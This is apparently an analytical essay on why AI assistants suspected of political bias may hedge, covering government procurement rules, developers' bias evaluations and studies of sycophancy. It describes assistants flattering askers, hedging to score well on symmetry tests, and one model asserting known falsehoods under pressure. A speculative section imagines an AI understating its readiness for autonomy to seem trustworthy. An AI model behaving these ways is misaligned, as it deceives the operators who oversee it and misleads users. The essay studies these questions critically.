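When the camp's answer is correct, 72 of the 80 neutral assistants and all 20 slanted ones give it. An official who checks the facts therefore lowers the probability that the developer is neutral from 0.80 to 0.78, even though the answer was right. After ten such answers, the probability is 0.58. An official who never finds out which answer was correct lowers it to 0.67 after one such answer. If neutral assistants were right 99 times in 100, the official who checks would still put the probability at 0.78 after ten correct answers. More accurate models therefore reduce the penalty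 on true statements, but only among people who check the statements.

If people suspect an AI assistant of favoring one side, a neutral developer has a reason to tilt it away from that side. We would then expect the assistant to be more reluctant to state facts that side likes than equally well-supported facts that side dislikes. If people suspect bias in both directions and a middle answer is available, the safest answer is a noncommittal one, as it was for the economist advising on the minimum wage. When a test forces a choice between two sides and the suspicions are about equal, most of the pressure to distort the answer should disappear.

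The theory also predicts that an assistant will hedge more when people doubt its developer's motives, as well as when the evidence is uncertain. For example, it would hedge more on a politically charged question than on a politically neutral one with equally mixed evidence.

In another of Morris's illustrations, an official takes advice from an expert who may be serving a special interest. For an AI assistant, the obvious special interest is its maker. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic, the company that makes it, will affect its answers to researchers examining the company or to users who want to compare Claude with its competitors. By Morris's reasoning, the distortion could also go the other way. A developer anxious to seem fair might train its assistant to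 play down the company's products even when they are the better choice.

### The pressure from governments and critics

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), explicitly identifies the suspected bias as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images of them.

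Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor still doesn't comply after having time to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

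The White House Office of Management and Budget turned this into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). By March 2026, agencies had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matched pairs of prompts on political topics, and for the instructions that tell a model how to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

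Neither document asks for vague answers, and truth-seeking would rule out false hedging. But false hedging is harder to catch than a blunt answer that looks ideological, which users can report, because the vendor can describe a vague answer as acknowledging uncertainty.

Procurement rules changed again on 19 October 2026, when a new contract clause took effect from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes the proposed version, which required models to be "developed and monitored" according to the unbiased AI principles. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards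 accurate and objective answers. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. GSA also capped what a vendor can owe for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order.

The Pentagon kept the original language. Its guidance makes compliance mandatory and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

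How much a vendor risks is less clear. Hickok (2026), in the online journal Lawfare, criticises the budget office's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

These rules reflect suspicion of one kind of bias, but developers are also suspected of the opposite kind. Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, reported a December 2026 speech by Vice President JD Vance as a warning about free speech. Vance described the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, as "extremely progressive in their politics", and predicted that they would embed their worldview in every answer. An opinion piece in The New Republic, *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that there was no evidence for this, and that Musk was the one who had been caught changing a chatbot's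 answers to match his beliefs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has asked what being free of "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

The New Republic piece also describes how social media companies responded to earlier suspicions of bias. After a 2016 report that Facebook's news curators had kept conservative stories off its trending list, the company invited prominent conservatives to a meeting. By 2019 it had staff working with right-leaning groups and had loosened an advertising policy that conservatives disliked. A 2021 review by two New York University researchers found no reliable evidence of hostility toward conservatives. The writer used to work for Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, so the selection of cases is probably one-sided. If the account is right, the companies moved away from the suspected bias whether or not it existed, as Morris's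 good advisor would.

A true statement can also count against an assistant. In January 2026 MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, published Claude's answers to questions about free speech. Claude had said that the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The group accepted that this was true but presented the exchange as evidence that Claude shared the Biden administration's "callous attitude toward free speech". It objected mostly to the other principles Claude went on to propose for private companies, so it was not criticizing Claude only for stating a fact.

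### What developers' own rules require

Anthropic's *constitution* for Claude sets out how the company wants the assistant to behave, and Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. In a passage that learntechmaury quotes in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". This combines two aims, being fair and looking fair, and "rightly" implies that they go together. Morris's model describes what happens when the two aims conflict.

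Other parts of the constitution discourage hedging. hugobowne's summary of its themes in *Claude's Constitution* lists freedom from "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, as part of honesty. Anthropic also considers excessive caution a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal, public framework for how its models should behave. In its summary of the 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes another line from that version, "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", and calls it a major shift from avoiding controversial subjects.

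That line is relevant to Morris's argument because it concerns what listeners should infer from silence. Saying nothing is safe for an advisor only as long as people associate silence with neutrality. If users came to treat silence as a sign of an agenda, as OpenAI suggests they should, an assistant would gain less by keeping quiet. But publishing the line doesn't make users think this way, and the line covers refusals more clearly than it covers long answers that never reach a conclusion.

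### Hedging without a motive

An assistant can hedge even if neither the model nor anyone at the company is protecting a reputation. Developers often train models on ratings from human graders, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Suppose the evidence on some question favours one camp, and the graders come equally from both. Graders from the favoured camp rate a plain answer 1 and the others rate it 0, so it averages 0.5. If everyone rates a vague answer 0.6, training will make the model vague.

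This needs a different remedy from Morris's problem. Better grading would help, but convincing the public that the developer is unbiased would not. If some graders checked the evidence and gave the plain answer 1 and the vague one 0.3, the plain answer would score higher once they made up more than one in eight of all graders.

Tests for political bias can have the same flaw. Suppose an evaluator asks ten pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether each of two parties' policies raised employment, and scores the assistant on how alike its two answers are. If the evidence is balanced on six pairs and favors one party on the other four, an accurate assistant scores 60%, while one that always replies that economists disagree scores 100%. Symmetry is a fair standard when the two tasks are alike, such as writing a persuasive essay for each side, but on questions of fact it rewards hedging. The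 budget office's memorandum also suggests comparing a model's performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which could reveal an assistant that is equally vague on both.

Reputation can still matter at an earlier stage, because a developer that fears accusations of bias may choose graders and tests that reward balance. The model then gives the answers that an advisor worried about looking biased would give, even though it doesn't reason about its reputation. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether Morris's mechanism or careless grading produced them.

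### A thousand answers instead of one

Morris's decision maker hears one message at a time, but an auditor can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, or a thousand questions once each, and see its overall policy for answering.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 factual questions with known answers, half favouring each side. A neutral assistant makes about 50 errors on each half, while a subtly slanted one makes 50 on one half and 100 on the other. A single answer would tell the auditor almost nothing, but chance would rarely move a count of 50 by more than about 15, so the slant would be obvious over the whole set. A neutral developer that expected such an audit could let its assistant state awkward truths, because nobody would judge it on a single answer.

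This resembles Orzach's advisors, who avoid suspicion by choosing a disclosure policy that the decision maker can see. The executive order allows for this to some extent, since vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, specifications and evaluations. Anthropic likewise says it publishes its constitution partly for transparency, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended.

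The comparison has limits. An audit of accuracy needs an answer key that both sides accept, and the most contested questions don't have one. A developer can also change a model after the audit, which is presumably why the GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report changes that materially increase bias. Critics can also still circulate a screenshot of one answer, regardless of the other 999.

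### Trained honesty

Morris's problem is also smaller if good advisors dislike lying in itself. Training could similarly dispose a model to tell the truth regardless of how its answers affect the developer's reputation. Anthropic argues that honesty is even more crucial for Claude than for humans because Claude's position and influence in society are different, in a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

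But an advisor whose pay depends on her reputation needs a strong distaste for lying to stay honest. The developer's income also depends on its reputation, so it has a motive to shade the assistant's answers, and it decides through training how strongly the assistant resists doing so. The rule against deliberate vagueness matters more here than the rule against false statements, since most hedged answers contain nothing false. Listeners must also believe that the training worked. Publishing the rules doesn't show that it did, although hugobowne notes that Anthropic also publishes evaluations of where Claude's behaviour departs from them.

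### An AI that could safely have more freedom

So far, the reputation at stake has been the developer's. In a more speculative case, the AI is the advisor, and the suspected bias is toward gaining power for itself. Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it wants what its operators want, and *misaligned* if it has other aims. Suppose operators ask an AI whether it can safely work with less supervision. If it is aligned and ready, the true answer is yes, but a misaligned AI that wanted freedom would also answer yes. The argument below extends Morris's model using invented numbers and is not a finding about any existing system.

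Suppose 90 of 100 AIs are aligned and 10 are misaligned, and half of the aligned ones are ready for more autonomy. If the aligned AIs answer honestly, 45 of them will say they are ready. All 10 misaligned AIs will say so too, so 82% of the claims will be true. If wrongly granting autonomy does ten times as much harm as rightly granting it does good, the operators need to be at least 91% sure that an AI is ready, so they will refuse all 55.

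An aligned AI that is ready now gets nothing by saying so. Claiming to be ready leaves the operators 82% sure that it is aligned, while asking for continued supervision would make them certain. If it expects to give valuable advice later, for instance about flaws in a safety test, it has a reason to understate its readiness. Once all the aligned AIs do this, only misaligned ones claim to be ready, and eventually they learn to stop. Every AI then gives the same answer, and the operators can't tell which are ready. If 99% of AIs were aligned, a claim to be ready would be true 98% of the time, and honest answers would work.

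There are good objections to carrying the argument further. In Morris's model the advisor's motives have no bearing on which state is true, but a misaligned AI is unsafe to free by definition, so whether it is ready depends partly on its motives. Morris's advisor also knows her own type. An AI may not know whether it is aligned, and if it asks for supervision for that reason, it is reporting real uncertainty rather than hedging. Sensible operators also would not decide on the AI's word. They can test it, read its logs and extend its freedom in small steps, so losing its testimony might matter little.

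The argument matters more for what we should want from an aligned AI. An AI that tried to look trustworthy by understating its abilities would be deceiving its operators. Deception is what operators most fear from a misaligned AI, and they couldn't easily tell the two apart. An aligned AI would do better to give its honest estimate and point to evidence that the operators can check without trusting it.

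### The case for reticence

The argument assumes that the advisor has observed something the user has not, so a noncommittal answer loses information. But an assistant has made no such observation about whether abortion is wrong. Declining to give a verdict leaves the user with the same facts as before, and with a judgement that many people think users should make for themselves.

We accept that judges and civil servants keep their politics out of their work, even if everyone trusts them, because they serve people who disagree deeply. An AI assistant has a further reason to do so. It talks to millions of people, and nudging them all the same way could narrow public debate even if its opinions were sensible. learntechmaury notes that Claude's constitution mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, apart from a list of prohibited acts that nearly everyone condemns.

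We can separate this norm from political correctness by asking whether the assistant should still hold back if everybody knew its developer was unbiased. In that case, Morris's advisor would have no reason to hold back, but the judge still would. A consistent rule also protects the assistant better than case-by-case caution, because nobody can infer anything from its silence on abortion if it never volunteers a view on the subject.

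The norm covers values, and most political questions mix values with facts. Suppose a user asks whether to support a higher minimum wage. A reticent assistant would give the best estimates of what happens to pay and jobs, explain how reliable they are, and leave the user to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. A hedging assistant would reply that economists disagree and that there are arguments on both sides. Neither takes a position, but the second also withholds evidence the user could have used. A developer suspected of bias has a reason to move from the first kind of answer to the second, and it can defend both as neutral.

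Human professionals are also accountable for how they use their discretion. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic's comparison of Claude with professionals leaves this out, since Claude has no licence to lose and no organisation bears the consequences of its bad decisions. A patient whose doctor withheld a relevant fact out of caution can complain to a regulator, but a user who gets a vague answer from an assistant will usually not know that it left anything out.

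## What do tests of AI assistants show about hedging?

A user who gets a vague answer can rarely tell what it left out, but someone who asks an assistant thousands of questions has a better chance. AI developers and university researchers published tests of that size in 2025 and 2026. Most of them measure whether an assistant treats two political sides alike. An assistant can pass such a test by being equally vague about both, so it matters whether each test's grading would catch vagueness.

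### The developers' own evaluations

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
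- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that is partly because few questions are political. If one question in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in almost 1% of political answers.

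A flat refusal would count against a model in this test, but presenting a settled question as open probably would not, because it isn't one of the five faults. An assistant that answered every disputed factual question by saying that experts disagree could avoid all five. The full grading instructions may be stricter, since OpenAI published only a simplified version.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair approach one issue from opposite sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. *Even-handedness* is whether both prompts get helpful answers with similar depth and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side with caveats or counterarguments. The third measure is how often the model refuses.

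Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

The refusal rate would detect an assistant that stays silent, but another measure rises when an assistant adds caveats, whether or not the evidence calls for them. The even-handedness score depends on the grader. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where GPT-5 and Claude disagreed. One case was pairs of answers that said only that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, which Claude graded as lacking even-handedness. So a Claude grader catches at least some hedging on political requests, but a different grader with the same instructions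 may not.

The graders agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% that Anthropic found among human graders. Agreement shows that the two models apply the instructions the same way, but both could be wrong. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that language models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised "far left" content 19% of the time and "far right" content only 2% of the time. A grader with that tendency could wrongly mark down a plain factual answer as slanted.

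None of the three measures checks an answer against the facts, so an honest assistant could lose marks when one side has much stronger evidence.

Anthropic also says that the character traits on which it has trained models since early 2024 include answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This comes close to the motive of Morris's good advisor, since it concerns what listeners will infer about the speaker. The trait doesn't tell the model to withhold facts, and Anthropic separately asks for factual accuracy and comprehensiveness. But stating a fact that one political camp likes can make the speaker seem to belong to that camp, so a model could satisfy the trait by leaving the fact out.

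The executive order against "woke" AI came in July 2025, and Anthropic published its evaluation in November. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. The order may have encouraged this, but it can't be the origin of traits that Anthropic was already training 18 months earlier. Reputation could still have been a motive, because people were suspicious of chatbots' politics before the order.

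Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 says the model is "substantially more likely" than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, and presents this as an example of matching or outperforming its predecessor. The change could reflect fairer coverage or more hedging, since either would make the model acknowledge opposing perspectives more often.

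Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to rely on memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. The older model therefore probably withheld some correct answers. This isn't evidence of political correctness, because declining when unsure conveys real uncertainty and the questions were not chosen for their politics.

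The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. A developer that relied on trained honesty to prevent shading would have to test for that honesty again in every model.

### Symmetry at the expense of substance

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure vagueness separately from one-sidedness in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They ask a model to argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs. The subjects in each pair play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan.

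A judge model then compares the two answers using a list of 38 techniques of slanted writing in seven categories. The techniques include picking only the studies that suit one side and presenting a group's most embarrassing members as typical. The judge looks for differences between the answers, so an assistant that hedges equally on both subjects scores well. Phan and colleagues point this out and add a second score for how directly and substantively the model helped with each request. A uniformly cautious assistant scores high on symmetry but low on helpfulness, and the reverse is true of one that eagerly argues whatever it is asked to.

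| Model | Symmetry | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The commercial models in the table don't seem to hedge uniformly, since their helpfulness is fairly high and their symmetry is low. But these requests are openly for one side of an argument, and a model might be more guarded when a user asks what is true.

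Phan and colleagues report that training a model on symmetry alone drives it towards hedging and refusal. They trained the smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on both symmetry and helpfulness, using about 500 prompts for each score. For symmetry, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, which was low for fence-sitting answers. If they had added the two instead, an empty but perfectly balanced answer could still have received the full symmetry reward.

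This is the clearest experimental support for the worry that tests of balance could make assistants vague, even without any concern for reputation. Phan and colleagues also gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions for encouraging even-handedness. Symmetry rose and helpfulness fell at about the same rate, so their average hardly changed. Some of the drop in helpfulness may have been proper reticence about questions of value, which the helpfulness score doesn't separate from evasion.

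The training method would not protect a true answer that one side dislikes. If the evidence on a factual question supports something close to the left-leaning answer, an accurate reply might be placed at 2, and the reward would pull it towards 3. Phan and colleagues say their method does not change consensus positions because it acts only on the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings. That works if both slanted answers accept the consensus. They also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position, and that the trained model inherits any imbalance in the two slanted answers.

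Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's paired prompts but 38% on their own symmetry score. Neither number is the model's true level of bias. The political economist Andrew Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems) that the US government has offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, leaving technology executives to decide.

### What people reward

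In an earlier study of perceived bias, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. On average, they couldn't distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral.

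The researchers then asked the models to be neutral. People found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to trust them and use the model. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived left-wing bias, particularly among Republicans.

The neutral answers used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". On the death penalty, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. The user loses nothing there, because the question depends on values and the answer still gives the arguments. But a developer that trained its models on such ratings would reward a tone, and the models might also use it on questions that have an answer.

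Hall suggests that people may see an assistant as biased for simply telling them the facts, and he planned to test this on topics where the facts are clear. If he is right, true statements can damage an assistant's reputation, as they can for Morris's advisor. The original study can't test this because its topics were mostly trade-offs between values.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what balance users want by having 7,434 people rate answers from five companies' models. The prompts were ten Reddit posts on each of 20 divisive issues. Some answers were the models' ordinary ones, some argued one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph. The balanced answers most often earned high and roughly equal approval from the two sides, with an average gap of less than five percentage points. On average, people's approval of the balanced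 answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers arguing their own side.

Stray and colleagues found that both sides of an issue approve of balanced answers. A balanced answer with two real arguments in it is informative, so developers don't have to be vague to be acceptable to both sides. They would also have a commercial reason to train for balance even if nobody had ever questioned their motives. But the study covered only issues of value, which would include whether to tax carbon but not whether the climate is changing, so it doesn't show how people rate a balanced answer to a question of fact.

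For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy discuss it with ChatGPT over three rounds. ChatGPT changed their minds less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. This supports a premise of Morris's argument, that listeners make less use of an advisor's knowledge when they suspect her of bias. It doesn't show that any developer trains its model to shade answers so that it stays persuasive.

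### Do the answers change with the audience?

If an assistant adjusts its answers to how the listener will judge it, those answers should change when the listener does. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice items from political quizzes and opinion surveys. They kept the wording of the items fixed and varied only an opening sentence in which the asker said who they were.

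They measured how often a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans, on the 500 survey items that most divided the two parties:

| Who is asking | Items on which the answers were closer to Democrats' (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By Törnberg and Schimmel's finer measure of distance, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, and all six showed the same asymmetry. This is partly because models that already lean left have little room to move further left. They also find that the models with the strongest initial lean moved furthest right.

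Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time when the asker gave no introduction, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When the models were asked to describe the unidentified asker, 94% of the responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. So the usual way of auditing a model already suggests a particular kind of listener. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence of behaviour, since a model's description of itself may not match how it produces its answers.

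Most of this looks like flattery, and Törnberg and Schimmel interpret it that way. But fear of looking biased could produce the same movement. Conservatives are most likely to suspect a chatbot of leaning left, so a model that adjusted its answers to avoid that suspicion would move right for them and hardly move for progressives. The model might also treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that such an instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the models expected a left-coded answer even when the prompt contained no such phrase.

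The experiment also included an asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI models, which is close to telling the model that someone is judging it. The answers hardly changed, although an assistant trying to lose a reputation for left-wing bias should have moved right. But the models already took the unidentified asker for a researcher, and the auditor didn't say which political bias she suspected. The models also had to pick one of the listed answers, which left little room for hedging.

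Other tests also give no sign that developers have overcorrected for the suspected bias by pushing their models past the middle. In Stray and colleagues' study, liberals approved of the ordinary answers of every company's models except Grok more than conservatives did. In Phan and colleagues' main example, a model wrote a harsher critique of the subject they code as right-wing. But Morris argues that suspicion of bias changes what an advisor says, and these tests measure only where the models have ended up. A model could lean left and still state fewer of the facts that the left likes than it would have if nobody had suspected it of bias. To test for that, we would need to know what the same model would have said without the suspicion.

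### Elections, rules and real users

For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the midterm elections. Each user's browser sent the same political questions from the user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of the answers.

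With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. CITP describes these analyses as preliminary. This flattery in ordinary use was far weaker than in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, where the asker announced her politics.

When asked for advice, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. Judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the test but asked which candidate the user should have voted for, given a stated priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026).

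Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the increase, because ChatGPT is unlikely to have become much better informed about the candidates within a fortnight. A rule against influencing votes is a better one. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. Caution about harm could also explain the increase, because a recommendation can't change a vote already cast. So could fear for the company's reputation, which would be most at risk before polling day. The change in wording from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" may also have affected the answers.

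A rule doesn't really compete with the reputational explanation, because a developer worried about its reputation would write rules. We can ask whether the rule withholds anything the user needs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend a candidate. Parikh's team then put the question to the underlying models through the interface for software developers, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

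The apps' refusals therefore don't mean that the models have no preference. But the two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. Even if every race had a right answer, their average accuracy could be at most 55%, so at least one of them offers little information. In that case, a user loses very little when an app won't recommend a candidate, but loses more when it won't report what a candidate has said or done.

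A Swedish study fits the prediction that advisors suspected of bias from several directions will take positions near the middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the study, in which researchers collected just over 148,000 texts from six models on 107 political issues before Sweden's parliamentary election. They classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were mostly near the middle. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender.

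Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, thinks most of the companies aim for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts. They could be responding to suspicion of bias, or they could think chatbots should leave political judgements to voters. The issues included whether to nationalise schools or cut taxes, which depend heavily on values. A middling answer on such an issue is a hedge only if the model had evidence for a different answer, and the classification doesn't record whether it did.

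### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the direction of bias the listener suspects in the assistant while keeping the evidence and the listener's own politics the same. An experiment that did so could show whether an assistant gives vague answers to avoid looking biased or for other reasons.

To test for hedging, the experimenter has to know what evidence the model has. Chung and Harbaugh did this by telling their consultants which project was good, and we could do it by giving the model a file of invented studies about a policy in an invented city. In some files, eight of ten studies would support a conclusion that the left likes. In others, eight of ten would support one that the right likes, and in the rest the studies would be evenly split. We couldn't simply compare the model's private and public answers, because Törnberg and Schimmel's models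 answered as if to an imagined listener even when nobody had introduced themselves.

A reader then asks the model what the studies show, so that she can make a decision. She states her own politics, and separately states whether she suspects AI assistants of leaning left, leaning right or neither. The two have to vary independently, because people who suspect a left-wing slant are usually on the right. One reader might be a Democrat who worries that chatbots tell Democrats what they want to hear. The explanations then predict different things:

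| Reason for vague answers | What vagueness should depend on |
|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | How evenly the studies are split |
| A rule against sharing opinions | Whether the question is about values or facts |
| Flattery | The reader's own politics |
| Caution about harm | How much damage a wrong answer could do |
| Fear of looking biased | Which way the reader suspects the assistant of leaning, and which side the studies favour |

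Suppose the model states the finding plainly for 80 of 100 left-friendly files and 80 of 100 right-friendly ones when the reader voices no suspicion. If she then suspects a slant, left or right, and only the count for files friendly to that side falls to 60, the model is shading its answers away from the suspected side. With 100 files of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 between the counts. If both counts fall to 60 whichever slant she suspects, the model is cautious about any accusation of bias, which is closer to the economist who says "keep" when the official worries about extremists on both sides.

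The test includes evenly split files because a vague answer is correct for them. A model that is just as vague about one-sided files is not responding to the evidence.

The assistant might also treat the reader's suspicion as a request to lean the other way. To check for this, the experimenter could tell some assistants that the reader will consult them on a dozen later decisions, and tell others that she will never return. In Morris's model, an advisor who cares only about influence has no reason to misreport to a listener who won't return. An assistant that was only following an implied request would behave the same way in both cases.

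If the model's answers didn't change at all, that would clear the model but not its developer, whose concern for its reputation works through training. A sentence in a prompt doesn't alter the training, but the experimenter could vary that too. Phan and colleagues changed the political habits of a small open model with about a thousand prompts, so a university group could afford to train two copies of one. One copy's grader would penalise anything that might look left-wing, and the other's would penalise anything that might look right-wing. Both copies would then answer questions about files they had not seen in training.

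If the first copy became vaguer about left-friendly findings and the second about right-friendly ones, we would know that suspicion can distort factual answers through training, even in a model that has no view about its own reputation. To show that any company's assistant had been through the same process, we would still need the company's full grading instructions and some record of why it chose them.
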